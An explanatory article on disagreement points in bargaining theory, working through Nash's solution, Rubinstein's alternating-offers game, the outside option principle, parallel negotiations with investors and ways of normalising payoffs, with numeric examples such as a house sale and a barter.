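# Disagreement Points in Bargaining: What Each Side Gets Without a Deal, and How That Limits the Split

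## What a disagreement point is

In bargaining theory, a disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that two parties get if they fail to agree. If a buyer and a seller cannot settle on a price, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods. The disagreement point sets the minimum each side will accept, and in the standard theory it also affects how the parties divide whatever is left above those minimums. The modern form of the idea comes from a paper that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

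Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a bargaining situation as one where the parties share an interest in cooperating but have conflicting interests over how to do it. In Muthoo's example, Aruna owns a house that she would sell for no less than £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, and each extra pound on the price moves a pound from Mohan to Aruna.

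*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that for years most economists thought the outcome of bargaining depended on a vague "bargaining ability", and that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, attributed it to psychological traits outside their model. Nash, by contrast, thought that a theorist could identify a single outcome by knowing what the parties could agree on, what would happen if they did not, and how each felt about risk.

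### Nash's set-up

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, begins with two people who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He idealises them as highly rational, able to compare their own desires accurately, fully informed of each other's tastes, and equal in bargaining skill. He singles out one of their possible futures, "the anticipation of no cooperation between the bargainers". Nash uses "anticipation" to mean a state of expectation, which may be certain or may involve chances.

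That no-cooperation future is an event, which an analyst has to turn into payoffs. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European imports while it prepares to join. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not become a member. The disagreement point is what that outcome is worth to the Union and to the country. In Kıbrıs's account, the analyst lists the possible agreements, works out what would happen without one, and values each outcome for both sides. The analyst then represents the negotiation as a set of payoff pairs, with the disagreement point marked as a further pair.

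The theory describes a negotiation only by its set of possible payoff pairs and its disagreement point. Two negotiations that share both must have the same solution, however different they are otherwise, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. It also means that nothing later in the calculation can correct a wrongly chosen disagreement point.

Either party can bring about disagreement alone by refusing a deal, so neither has to accept less than its disagreement payoff. Theorists call an agreement *individually rational* when it gives each party at least that much.

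### Measuring payoffs

Nash measures payoffs in utility, a numerical scale that he builds from a person's choices among gambles. In his example, a Mr Smith might get a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose he might also get no car, and we set no car at 0 and the Cadillac at 10. If Smith finds a guaranteed Buick as good as a 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac and a 30 per cent chance of no car, the Buick is at 7. The 0 and 10 are arbitrary, because Smith's choices determine everything about the scale except its zero and the size of its unit. If u is a good utility scale for Smith, so is au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are both good scales of temperature.

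Nash's worked example involves no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigns each object a utility for each of them, and by these utilities Bill's belongings are worth 12 to Bill and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. If they do not trade, each keeps what he has, so the disagreement point is (12, 6). In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill ends with 24 and Jack with 11, gains of 12 and 5.

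Since the zero point of each utility scale is arbitrary, one can subtract 12 from Bill's scale and 6 from Jack's, which moves the disagreement point to (0, 0) and leaves the gains unchanged. Nash does this from the start, so the symbols d1 and d2 do not appear in the 1950 paper. The units of the two scales are also arbitrary and unrelated, so Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's gain of 5 do not show that Bill benefited more from the trade.

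Bargaining is simpler to analyse when each party's utility rises roughly in line with money over the amounts at stake. Both can then measure their payoffs in pounds, and one can compensate the other directly. Economists call these *transferable payoffs* because one party can transfer them to the other one for one. Chen's lecture slides, *Bargaining* (2008), give the example of two people who get 4 and 6 if they form a partnership and 2 each if they do not. Without side payments, they can only accept or reject that one agreement. If one can pay the other an amount t, they can reach any pair of payoffs that adds up to 10.

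### The terms, applied to the house

When payoffs are transferable, a few symbols can describe the whole problem. In the table, Aruna is party 1 and Mohan is party 2. Aruna's payoff is the price if she sells the house and its value to her if she does not. Mohan's payoff is the house's value to him minus the price if he buys it and zero if he does not.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | House sale |
|---|---|---|---|
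| Total | V | Everything the parties have to divide if they agree, before any subtraction | £70,000 |
| Disagreement payoff | d1, d2 | What a party gets if they reach no agreement | £50,000 and £0 |
| Disagreement point | (d1, d2) | The two disagreement payoffs as a pair | (£50,000, £0) |
| Normalised disagreement payoff | q1, q2 | A disagreement payoff divided by the total, d/V | about 0.71 and 0 |
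| Gain from agreement | G | What agreeing adds for the two together, V − d1 − d2 | £20,000 |
| Feasible set | none | All pairs of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing | Pairs adding up to £70,000 or less |
| Bargaining range | d1 to V − d2 | The individually rational ways of dividing the whole total, by party 1's payoff | £50,000 to £70,000 |
| Bargaining weight | α | The fraction of the gain from agreement that goes to party 1 | One half at a price of £60,000 |

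The bargaining range is narrower than the set of individually rational agreements because it includes only those that divide the whole total between the two sides. A deal that gave Aruna £55,000, Mohan £10,000 and their lawyers £5,000 would be individually rational but outside the bargaining range.

Muthoo uses "surplus" for the £20,000 gain from agreement, while Binmore and colleagues use it for the whole dollar that their two players divide. Either usage is fine, but mixing them causes confusion. If we count only what each side gains, the house sale has a total of £20,000 and a disagreement point of (£0, £0). The possible prices are the same, but q1 falls from 0.71 to 0. A normalised disagreement payoff is therefore meaningful only when the analyst measures the total and the disagreement payoff from the same zero.

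When both parties have a fallback, the range of possible splits shrinks from both ends. In CORE Econ's *1.6 People in conflict over possible benefits*, a textbook chapter, a smelting firm and a worker can reach payoffs that sum to 220. Without a deal, the worker would get 50 by leaving town and the firm would get 60 by moving elsewhere. So the gain from agreement is 110, and the worker's payoff must be between 50 and 160.

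### Nash's solution

The *Nash solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. In the barter between Bill and Jack, that product is 12 × 5 = 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would double both products, so the arbitrary units don't affect which agreement is chosen. When payoffs are transferable, both parties gain the same amount of money. In the house sale, the price is therefore £60,000 and each party gains £10,000, although Aruna's payoff is six times Mohan's.

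Nash derives this rule from four conditions that any acceptable solution must meet. The parties must not settle on one agreement when another would be better for both. If the situation is the same for both sides, they must get the same. Changing the zero or the unit of a utility scale must not change the agreement. And if they would choose some agreement from a large set, they must still choose it when some of the others are removed. Kıbrıs reports a continuing dispute about this last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2022), in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty*, an article on patent damages, interpret it as requiring that the disagreement point already account for every threat the parties might make. That is sensible advice for choosing d1 and d2, but it differs from Nash's condition.

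Nash's condition about symmetrical situations reflects his assumption that both sides bargain with equal skill. Later writers drop this condition most readily in applied work. Kryskowski and Kryskowski think equal strength is "generally not realistic" between a patent holder and a licensee. They let the bargaining weight α take any value between zero and one, with Nash's original solution as the case where α is one half.

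Nash offered the solution as an account of what rational bargainers would do. Kıbrıs points out that one can also read it as advice to an arbitrator about a good compromise. Evidence about how people actually divide money bears mainly on Nash's reading.

### Two costs that are easy to confuse

Kryskowski and Kryskowski define a disagreement payoff as "the opportunity cost of making the deal". This definition is correct, but it confuses many readers because failing to make the deal also has an opportunity cost.

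Suppose Aruna and Mohan are about to sign at £60,000. By signing, Aruna gives up a house worth £50,000 to her. This is her *opportunity cost of agreeing*, and it equals her disagreement payoff. If the sale falls through, she is worse off by £10,000, the agreed payoff minus the disagreement payoff. This is her *cost of not agreeing*. Mohan's opportunity cost of agreeing is £0, and his cost of not agreeing is £10,000.

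If the price is instead £52,000, Aruna's opportunity cost of agreeing is still £50,000, but her cost of not agreeing drops to £2,000. Because the cost of not agreeing depends on the price, it can't be used to calculate the price, as the disagreement payoff can. Someone who mistook £10,000 for Aruna's disagreement payoff would find a gain from agreement of £60,000, add half of it to the £10,000, and recommend a price of £40,000, which Aruna would refuse because she can get £50,000 without a deal.

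The same subtraction appears in ordinary decisions. In CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives*, a concert is worth $30 to someone after the price of the ticket, and the next best option, an evening's babysitting, is worth $22. The opportunity cost of the concert is $22. The remaining $8 is an economic rent, which corresponds to the cost of not agreeing. A lecturer writing for the IEA, a British think tank, also defines cost as the next best alternative and treats the difference between the two options as a separate idea.

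Two sides can get equal payoffs from a deal but stand to lose very different amounts if it fails. In an exercise from CORE Econ's *2.2 Changing the rules*, a worker and a smelting firm settle on 110 each, when the worker could have had 50 elsewhere and the firm 85. If the deal collapsed, the worker would lose 60 and the firm 25.

A disagreement payoff is what a side would get without a deal, minus the cost of getting it. A patent holder who could earn 50 from a different licensee, at a cost of 40, has a disagreement payoff of 10. In 2005, Ferraro and Taylor asked 199 professional economists a similar question. A person has a free ticket to see Eric Clapton and would otherwise pay $40 to see Bob Dylan, a concert worth $50 to that person. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton? *What is opportunity cost* (Jones, 2020) lists the replies: 50 chose $0, 43 chose $10, 51 chose $40 and 55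 chose $50. Ferraro and Taylor counted only $10 as right, the value of the Dylan concert less its ticket. Potter and Sanders later defended the profession by allowing for other ways of accounting for the cost, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do economists understand the concept of opportunity cost?* (2012), but bargaining theory still needs the net figure.

### What the 1950 model leaves out

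Nash considers only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The house sale meets this condition because nothing Mohan does after walking away changes what the house is worth to Aruna. Wage talks, which Nash names as an application, meet it only if withholding labour is the worst the union can do. A picket that turns customers away does not meet it. Esteban and Sákovics build a model for such cases, in which the parties' disagreement payoffs depend on how the open conflict between them would end, and therefore on what they are fighting over.

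Nash also considers only cases in which both people could gain. In *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, Osborne (2018) makes this part of the definition of a bargaining problem by requiring that some feasible pair of payoffs give each party more than its disagreement payoff. With transferable payoffs, this means that the gain from agreement must be positive. Both people need not end up better off, however. If two people agree to toss a coin for a prize they cannot divide, only one gets anything, but Nash still counts this as a bargain from which both could gain.

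Within these limits Nash could treat disagreement as a single outcome with known payoffs. Later work requires three more terms. A *deadlock payoff* is what a party gets while talks continue without a deal, such as Aruna's enjoyment of living in the house. An *outside option*, or breakdown payoff, is the best a party can get once talks end for good, such as a firm offer from another buyer. A *threat point* is a disagreement point that results from actions the parties commit to taking if talks fail.

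### The order of work

Applying all this to a particular negotiation takes five steps.

1. Identify what would happen without an agreement, and what each party would then get, net of costs.
2. Scale each disagreement payoff by the total, to get q1 and q2.
3. Check that q1 and q2 add up to no more than one, since otherwise no division can satisfy both parties.
4. Calculate the split by giving each party its disagreement payoff and dividing the gain from agreement according to α.
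5. Allow for threats and hidden information. A party may be able to change the disagreement point before the talks begin, or may know its own disagreement payoff while the other side has to guess, and either possibility can send the analyst back to the first step.

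## Deciding which kind of failure the disagreement point describes

Aruna and Mohan's talks can fail by deadlock, if they drag on without a deal, or by breakdown, if one side leaves for good. If Mohan is the only person who wants the house, either failure is worth £50,000 to Aruna. If a second buyer has made her a firm offer of £56,000, she gets that after a breakdown, but a deadlock still leaves her with £50,000.

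The price depends on which figure is used as d1 in Nash's formula. If d1 is £50,000, the price is £60,000, and if d1 is £56,000, it is £63,000. Economists commonly used the breakdown figure, particularly in models of wages. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that the right choice depends on whether the parties want to settle because they dislike waiting or because they fear that the talks will collapse.

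They modeled the talks as a game with explicit moves, solved it, and checked which disagreement point makes Nash's formula give the same answer. For simplicity, suppose the total is 1, a deadlock is worth zero to each party, and payoffs are transferable.

### Where breakdown is the right choice

The disagreement point describes a breakdown when each side makes a single, final demand. In a game that Nash published in 1953, party 1 demands x and party 2 demands y at the same time. If the total covers both demands, each party gets what it asked for. If not, the talks end and the parties get d1 and d2. Neither party can make a second offer, so the talks can fail only by breaking down.

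Almost any division can sustain itself in this game, because if party 2 is going to demand 0.2, party 1 does best to demand 0.8, and vice versa. Nash therefore supposed that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Let p be the chance that the two demands fit, which falls as x + y rises. Party 1 then expects d1 + (x − d1)p. A slightly larger demand gives party 1 more if the demands fit, but raises the risk of losing x − d1. These two effects balance at party 1's best demand, and the same is true for party 2, who risks losing y − d2. Both face the same p, falling at the same rate, so x − d1 = y − d2. Both parties gain equally over their breakdown payoffs, which is the Nash solution. If party 1 could get 0.4 elsewhere and party 2 nothing, their shares approach 0.7 and 0.3 as the uncertainty shrinks.

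Sealed bids that nobody can revise come close to this game. Most negotiations don't, because a party who calls an offer final can usually make another one the next day. As Binmore (1988) writes in *Social Contract II*, "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment". Something has to enforce the commitment, and a model that simply assumes enforcement may give the parties a power they don't have.

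Breakdown also fits when talks can continue but might collapse for reasons outside the parties' control. Suppose they take turns making offers and do not mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a 10 per cent chance that the talks end for good. Party 1 would then get 0.4 and party 2 nothing. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives the equations for this game, in which each side offers the other what the other could expect from refusing. Party 1 gets about 0.716 when it makes the first offer and about 0.684 when party 2 does. As the chance of collapse goes to zero, both figures approach 0.7.

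Party 1 would never choose to leave for 0.4 when a deal would give it about 0.7. The 0.4 still affects the deal because the talks could collapse anyway. Party 1 would then get 0.4, while party 2 would lose everything it could hope to gain. Party 1 can therefore refuse an offer more safely.

### Offers that alternate with nobody leaving

Now suppose that nothing outside the talks can end them and the parties settle because they are impatient. Osborne builds up the game from a single offer. If party 1 makes the only offer and a refusal leaves both with nothing, party 1 can keep everything, because party 2 gains nothing by refusing. If party 2 can refuse and then make one last offer, and neither side loses anything by waiting, party 2 gets everything.

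Impatience slightly reduces the advantage of making the last offer. Suppose a payoff received one round later is worth δ times as much today, with δ below 1. Party 2 could get the whole total in the second round, which is worth δ now, so party 1 has to offer δ in the first round and keeps 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9, party 1 keeps 0.1. The split still depends almost entirely on who happens to make the last offer, and real talks rarely have a round that everyone knows to be the last.

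Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game therefore has no last round. The parties take turns making offers until someone accepts. To judge which plans are reasonable, Rubinstein used *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of plans that neither party would want to depart from at any point in the talks, including points that the plans never reach. This rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out when the moment came.

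A short argument by Avner Shaked and John Sutton gives the solution. Let M be the most that a party making an offer can get in any equilibrium, and m the least. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one, so refusing is worth between δm and δM today. The party making the offer therefore gets at most 1 − δm and at least 1 − δM. Putting the second limit into the first gives M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δM), which simplifies to M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Putting the first into the second gives m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, whoever makes the first offer gets 0.526, the other side gets 0.474, and they agree immediately.

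The advantage of going first comes from the delay between offers. If both parties discount the future at 10 per cent a year and can make only one offer a year, the first to offer gets about 0.525. With an offer every week, it gets about 0.5005. Very short delays are also the realistic case, since a party who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait before making a counteroffer. As the delay approaches zero, each party's share approaches 0.5, which is the Nash solution with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Those are the deadlock payoffs, because neither party can leave this game and the only way to fail is to refuse offers forever.

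This result assumes that the parties are equally patient. If they discount at rates ρ1 and ρ2, party 1's share in the limit is ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2), so the more patient party gets more. If each party instead pays a fixed sum for every round of delay, party 1 gets everything when its cost is lower, however small the difference. Binmore and colleagues also warn that the limit does not hold if the parties can divide the money only coarsely. If they must split a dollar into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

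### Adding the right to leave

Suppose party 1 now has an outside option worth e, which it can take immediately after refusing an offer, and party 2 has none. Party 1 gets x when it makes the offer.

1. When party 2 makes the offer, party 1 can refuse and leave, which is worth e, or refuse and make the next offer, which is worth δx today. Party 2 has to offer whichever of these is larger, and keeps the rest.
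2. When party 1 makes the offer, party 2 can refuse and then keep that remainder one round later. Party 1 therefore offers δ times the remainder, so x = 1 − δ(1 − the larger of e and δx).
3. If δx is the larger, e drops out of the equation and x is 1/(1 + δ), just as it was when nobody could leave. This is the case as long as e is no more than δ/(1 + δ), or 0.474 when δ is 0.9.
4. If e is above that level, x = 1 − δ(1 − e). With e = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, party 1 gets 0.64 when it makes the first offer and 0.6 when party 2 does.
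5. As the delays shrink, party 1's payoff approaches 0.5 if e is below 0.5, and approaches e if e is above 0.5.

The outside option only sets a floor on what a party receives. The parties divide the total as though neither had an outside option. If that would give one party less than it could get by leaving, that party gets exactly its outside option and the other gets the rest. Economists call this rule "deal me out", or the outside option principle. The older practice of using the outside options as the disagreement payoffs d1 and d2 is called "splitting the difference".

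| Party 1's outside option (party 2 has none) | Party 1's payoff, splitting the difference | Party 1's payoff, floor rule | Party 1's payoff in the game when δ = 0.9 and it offers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.640 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.820 |

With outside options of (0.4, 0), splitting the difference gives the parties 0.7 and 0.3, while the floor rule gives them 0.5 each. With (0.6, 0), splitting the difference gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the floor rule gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each 0.1 increase in party 1's outside option raises its payoff by 0.05 under splitting the difference. Under the floor rule, the increase has no effect until the option reaches 0.5, after which it raises the payoff by the full 0.1.

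In the house sale, the floor rule leaves the price at £60,000 when the second buyer offers £56,000. Aruna could threaten to sell to that buyer unless Mohan pays £63,000, but if Mohan answers with £60,000, leaving would cost her £4,000. If the second buyer offered £64,000, she would leave rather than accept £60,000. Mohan would then have to match the £64,000, but he would not have to pay the £67,000 that splitting the difference gives.

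### When impatience and the risk of collapse are both present

Many talks have both features. Binmore and colleagues give a formula for this case in the limit of very short delays. Suppose that talks collapse at a rate of λ a year, that party 1 would get b1 after a collapse, and that it discounts the future at ρ1 a year. With deadlock still worth zero, the right disagreement payoff is

d1 = λb1/(λ + ρ1).

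The disagreement payoff d1 is the value today, to party 1, of refusing every offer and waiting for the talks to collapse. Suppose a collapse gives party 1 b1 = 0.4 and party 2 nothing, and both discount at 5 per cent a year. If the talks collapse at a rate λ of 5 per cent a year, d1 is 0.2 and party 1 gets 0.6 in a deal. If λ is 45 per cent, d1 is 0.36 and party 1 gets 0.68. The two simple answers, 0.5 and 0.7, are the limits as λ approaches zero and infinity, so an analyst who can estimate λ can calculate where between them the share falls.

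This formula does not include outside options that a party can take voluntarily. Such an option affects the outcome only if it is worth more to that party than what the formula would give them. If this is true for both parties, they will not agree.

The survey applies the same reasoning to wage bargaining during a strike. The disagreement payoffs should be what the workers and the firm each receive per week while the strike lasts. The workers might receive strike pay, and the firm might still earn money from its inventory. The wage the workers could earn at another firm is instead an outside option, though whether it affects actual wages is an empirical question.

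Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the two rules against each other in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). They thought economists had often treated outside options "naively" by using them as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. They predicted instead that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. This floor rule predicted the outcomes well compared with splitting the difference. A test like this needs mid-sized outside options, because the rules give the same answer when the option is worth nothing and differ most when it is worth half the total. The result supports the floor rule when leaving the talks is a choice, but it gives no reason to use the rule when an accident could end them.

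### When the floor rule fails

The floor rule depends on when a party can leave. In the game above, a party has to hear an offer and refuse it before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues think this describes face-to-face bargaining. Shaked had in mind markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. There, someone can make an offer, hear a refusal and hang up, so they can threaten that an offer is their last.

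Suppose that only party 1 can do this, with δ = 0.9. If party 2 always believed the threat, party 1 could demand the whole total. Party 2 would then have to offer 0.9 on its own turn, so staying after a refusal would be worth 0.81 to party 1 today. If party 2 never believed the threat, staying would bring party 1 the usual 0.474 a round later, worth about 0.43 today. An outside option below 0.43 is never worth taking, and one above 0.81 always is. Between those values, whether party 1 should leave depends on how much it expects from staying, and either a high or a low expectation can hold in equilibrium. An option of 0.4 still makes no difference, as under the floor rule. But an option of 0.6 no longer fixes party 1's payoff at 0.6, because a range of divisions is now possible in equilibrium.

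Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, compares this case with a model by Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics in which both parties can leave after any refusal. In that model, the floor rule fails even when the outside options are worth nothing. The party making the current offer can demand everything and threaten to leave if refused. If it stayed instead, the other party could make the same demand and threat in the next round, and might take everything. Leaving with nothing is then no worse than staying, so the threat can be credible. The threat need not be credible, however, and many divisions are possible.

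*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* finds much the same for a worker who has a better offer from another firm and can leave after any refusal. If the worker and the current employer are patient enough, the wage could be anything from the outside offer up to the entire net surplus, and in some equilibria the worker does leave. The outside offer is still a minimum, but the theory no longer implies that matching it will be enough.

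An outside option can also be a deal that someone still has to negotiate. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one good and two possible buyers. Suppose the good is worth 10 to the first buyer, 6 to the second and nothing to the seller, who chooses which buyer to talk to in each round. The floor rule predicts a sale to the first buyer at 6, because an equal split would give the seller only 5 and the second buyer would pay up to 6. This happens when everyone is very patient and ignores earlier rounds. If they can take earlier rounds into account, the price can be anything from 5 to 10.

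A price below 6 is possible when everyone expects the seller to return to whichever buyer has just refused, because the buyers then hardly compete and the seller gains little from having an alternative. A price near 10 is possible when the keener buyer expects a refusal to send the seller into a long and fruitless negotiation with the other buyer, which makes paying a high price at once better than waiting. Abreu and Manea recover the floor rule by adding two conditions. A failed round with a buyer must not sharply raise that buyer's chance of getting the good relative to the other's, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail. They find both conditions plausible but leave it to researchers to judge them case by case. In practice, a signed offer from another buyer is much better evidence of a floor than knowing only that another buyer exists.

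Outside options can also change during talks. In one model that Cunyat discusses, an option that varies over time affects the deal if it is good enough in even one period. In another, each offer a party makes improves the other side's outside option. The parties then open with offers they do not mean seriously, because a generous offer would give the other side a reason to leave.

### Parallel talks

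A seller with one good can complete only one sale, but an entrepreneur raising money may need several investors at once. The payoff from failing to agree with one investor then depends on what happens with the others. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining* (Kagan, Hyndman and Qi, 2026) studies this case with a model and an experiment.

In the experiment, a startup can take up to 200 units of investment. It has a 20 per cent chance of becoming worth 11 times what investors put in, and otherwise it is worth only what they put in, so the full 200 has an expected value of 600. With a single investor and no other income for the entrepreneur, the disagreement point is easy to find, because without a deal the investor keeps the 200 and the entrepreneur gets nothing. Agreement therefore produces a gain of 400, and splitting it equally gives the entrepreneur 200, or a third of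 the company.

When an entrepreneur bargains with two investors who have 100 each, the disagreement point depends on what happens to one deal if the other falls through. Kagan and colleagues begin with the common assumption that the remaining deal stands on the same terms. Nash's solution for each pair of entrepreneur and investor then gives each investor about 27 per cent of the company and the entrepreneur about 47 per cent. With both investors in, the entrepreneur's stake has an expected value of 280. If one dropped out, the entrepreneur would keep about 73 per cent of a company with an expected value of 300, or 220. The entrepreneur therefore gains 60 from each deal. Each investor also gains 60, because their 100 becomes a stake worth 160.

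Other assumptions give very different answers. If the remaining investor would renegotiate as the startup's only backer, the entrepreneur could expect 100 after losing one investor. The same method then gives the entrepreneur 33 per cent, no more than with a single large investor. If the second deal would collapse along with the first, the entrepreneur's disagreement payoff is zero and the share falls to 22 per cent. A second investor helps the entrepreneur only if the parties expect each deal to survive the failure of the other.

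The participants did not bargain as the common assumption predicts. When all the deals went through, entrepreneurs kept about eight percentage points more of the company with one investor than with two. Entrepreneurs with two investors were more likely to raise at least some money, and when failed talks were counted, average profits were statistically indistinguishable. When Kagan and colleagues gave entrepreneurs an income of 160 if all talks failed, entrepreneurs did better with one investor on both measures. The researchers conclude that the model should assume different beliefs about what follows a failed negotiation, which brings its predictions closer to the data.

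Funding records appear to point the other way. In 2,747 investment rounds for American software startups, investors tended to get a smaller combined share when there were more of them, especially in later and larger rounds. But strong companies may both attract more investors and give away less, so the records cannot show how an extra investor affects the bargain.

### When nothing counts as failing to agree

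Sometimes the parties will keep dealing with each other whether or not they agree, and nobody can say what they would do without an agreement. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, gives the example of two roommates in the only available apartment in town who are negotiating over cleaning, cooking, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they will still live together and settle into some pattern of behaviour, but the description of the problem is not enough to determine which one.

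The missing fact can determine the split. Suppose good house rules would be worth a total of 10 to the two roommates, and they can compensate each other in money. Without rules, they might fall into a pattern worth 4 to the first roommate and 1 to the second, or one worth 2 and 5. If the disagreement point is (4, 1), Nash's solution gives them 6.5 and 3.5. If it is (2, 5), they get 3.5 and 6.5.

Vartiainen proposes choosing the agreement and the reference point together. Among all pairs of feasible outcomes in which one is better for both parties than the other, the method selects the pair with the largest product of gains. Vartiainen proves that this is the only method that satisfies extended versions of Nash's four conditions. For the roommates, starting from (4, 1) produces gains of 2.5 each and a product of 6.25, while starting from (2, 5) produces gains of 1.5 each and a product of 2.25.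 If no feasible outcome has a lower sum than (4, 1), the method selects (4, 1) as the reference point and (6.5, 3.5) as the agreement.

When payoffs are transferable, this amounts to choosing the outcome with the lowest combined payoff. That gives an arbitrator a definite rule, but it is weak as a prediction, because nothing in the method shows that the roommates would end up at (4, 1) if they failed to agree. Vartiainen criticises earlier work on arbitration for not explaining why its chosen disagreement point would come about, but the conditions in the new method don't explain this either. They define a reasonable choice of reference point and don't describe how people behave when they have no rules.

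Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt treat moral uncertainty as bargaining between moral theories, and their approach has the same gap. Someone who is unsure which of two theories is right can look for the action that representatives of the two would agree on. But the representatives are imaginary, and the person has to act in any case, so no actual event corresponds to a failure to agree. One could stipulate that a lottery would then choose a theory, with chances equal to the person's confidence in each, or that each theory would get the worst available action by its own standards. These stipulations give different disagreement points and may recommend different actions. An analyst could at least observe what happens in apartments similar to the roommates', but there is nothing comparable to observe here, so the choice of stipulation needs a moral or practical defence.

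### Finding the right event

For an actual negotiation, these questions usually identify the event.

- What happens on the day after a refusal? If the parties can simply make new offers, start from the deadlock payoffs.
- Is any offer really final, and what would stop the party who made it from making another? If something would, use the breakdown payoffs.
- Could something outside the parties' control end the talks? If so, estimate how likely that is compared with how impatient they are, and use the formula that combines the two.
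- Would a party with an outside option prefer it to the split calculated without it? If not, leave it out. If so, that party gets the value of its option, provided that it can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side.
- Is the outside option a firm offer or a deal still to be negotiated?
- If this deal failed, would the party's other deals stand, change or collapse?

If nothing could force the talks to end, an outside offer that a party would never accept should not change the calculated split. If it does, the calculation has probably used the wrong event. Another bad sign is a disagreement point that mixes the two kinds of failure, such as strike pay for the workers and the profit from a replacement workforce for the firm. No single event could produce both payoffs, because the workers receive strike pay only while the dispute lasts and the firm has a permanent new workforce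 only once it is over. The same outside option should not serve as both d1 and a floor. If an entrepreneur's fallback in talks with each of two investors is the other's money, the analyst should check that each investor would still pay after the other walked away.

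## Scaling by the total and checking that an agreement is possible

Once an analyst knows what each side would get without a deal, they have to put those figures on the same scale and check that there is at least one deal both sides would accept. They can then calculate a split.

Suppose two firms could earn 200 by working together. Without a deal, the first firm (party 1) would earn 60 and the second (party 2) would earn 40. The total V is 200, the disagreement point is (60, 40), and the gain from agreement G is 200 − 60 − 40 = 100. Party 1 will accept no less than 60. Party 2 will accept no less than 40, which leaves at most 160 for party 1. Party 1's bargaining range is therefore 60 to 160, and party 2's is 40 to 140.

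### Subtracting and dividing

An analyst can normalise these figures by subtracting or dividing. Nash subtracted, setting each person's utility without cooperation to zero. Kryskowski and Kryskowski divide, expressing every payoff from a patent licence as a fraction of the operating income that the patented technology would generate.

| | Original figures | After subtracting the disagreement payoffs | After dividing by the total |
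|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Disagreement point | (60, 40) | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| Gain from agreement | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Party 1's bargaining range | 60 to 160 | 0 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

Subtracting the disagreement payoffs preserves each party's gain but removes the starting level. A deal that pays 110 to party 1 is a gain of 50 on either scale. But someone who sees only a total of 100 and a disagreement point of (0, 0) can't tell whether the firms would have earned 60 and 40 on their own, or 5,000 and 0.

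Dividing by the total preserves proportions, so the normalised figures still show that party 1 could get three-tenths of the total without a deal, 1.5 times what party 2 could get. They don't show whether the total is 200 pounds or 200 million. Kryskowski and Kryskowski consider this an advantage because the two sides can discuss fractions of the profit without knowing the exact dollar amounts.

Subtraction treats each party separately, taking 60 off party 1's figures and 40 off party 2's. Dividing by the total requires adding the two parties' payoffs together, so the payoffs must be in a unit that means the same thing for both.

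The barter between Bill and Jack shows what happens without a common unit of utility. If Nash's utilities were sums of money, giving each object to whoever values it more would produce the largest total, 36. Bill and Jack start with 12 and 6, so their normalised disagreement payoffs would be 0.33 and 0.17. But the units of the two utility scales are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Bill's numbers by ten changes nothing about what he wants, but the largest total becomes 340, reached by giving him every object. The normalised disagreement payoffs are then 0.35 and 0.02. Jack's has fallen by almost nine-tenths, though his possessions and preferences are the same.

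Transferable payoffs remove this problem. On Nash's graph, the deals that both bargainers prefer to no deal then form a right-angled triangle with two equal sides. For Bill and Jack, each of those sides would be 18 long, the gain from agreement.

Some scales don't need a common unit because they adjust each party's payoffs separately. In proving Nash's theorem, Kıbrıs sets each party's disagreement payoff to 0 and its Nash solution payoff to 1. This shortens the proof, but an analyst would have to find the Nash solution before using the scale.

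Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, divide each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get. Their parties are groups of people about whom a single statistical model makes predictions, and the disagreement point is a crude baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. In data on incomes in North Dakota, non-white workers had roughly ten times as much to gain from a better model as white workers did. The model that Han and colleagues recommend gave each group 57 per cent of its largest possible gain. For the two firms, the largest possible gain is 100 each, so this measure is a firm's share of the gain from agreement. The measure can't be used to check whether a deal is possible, because it is undefined when a party can gain nothing.

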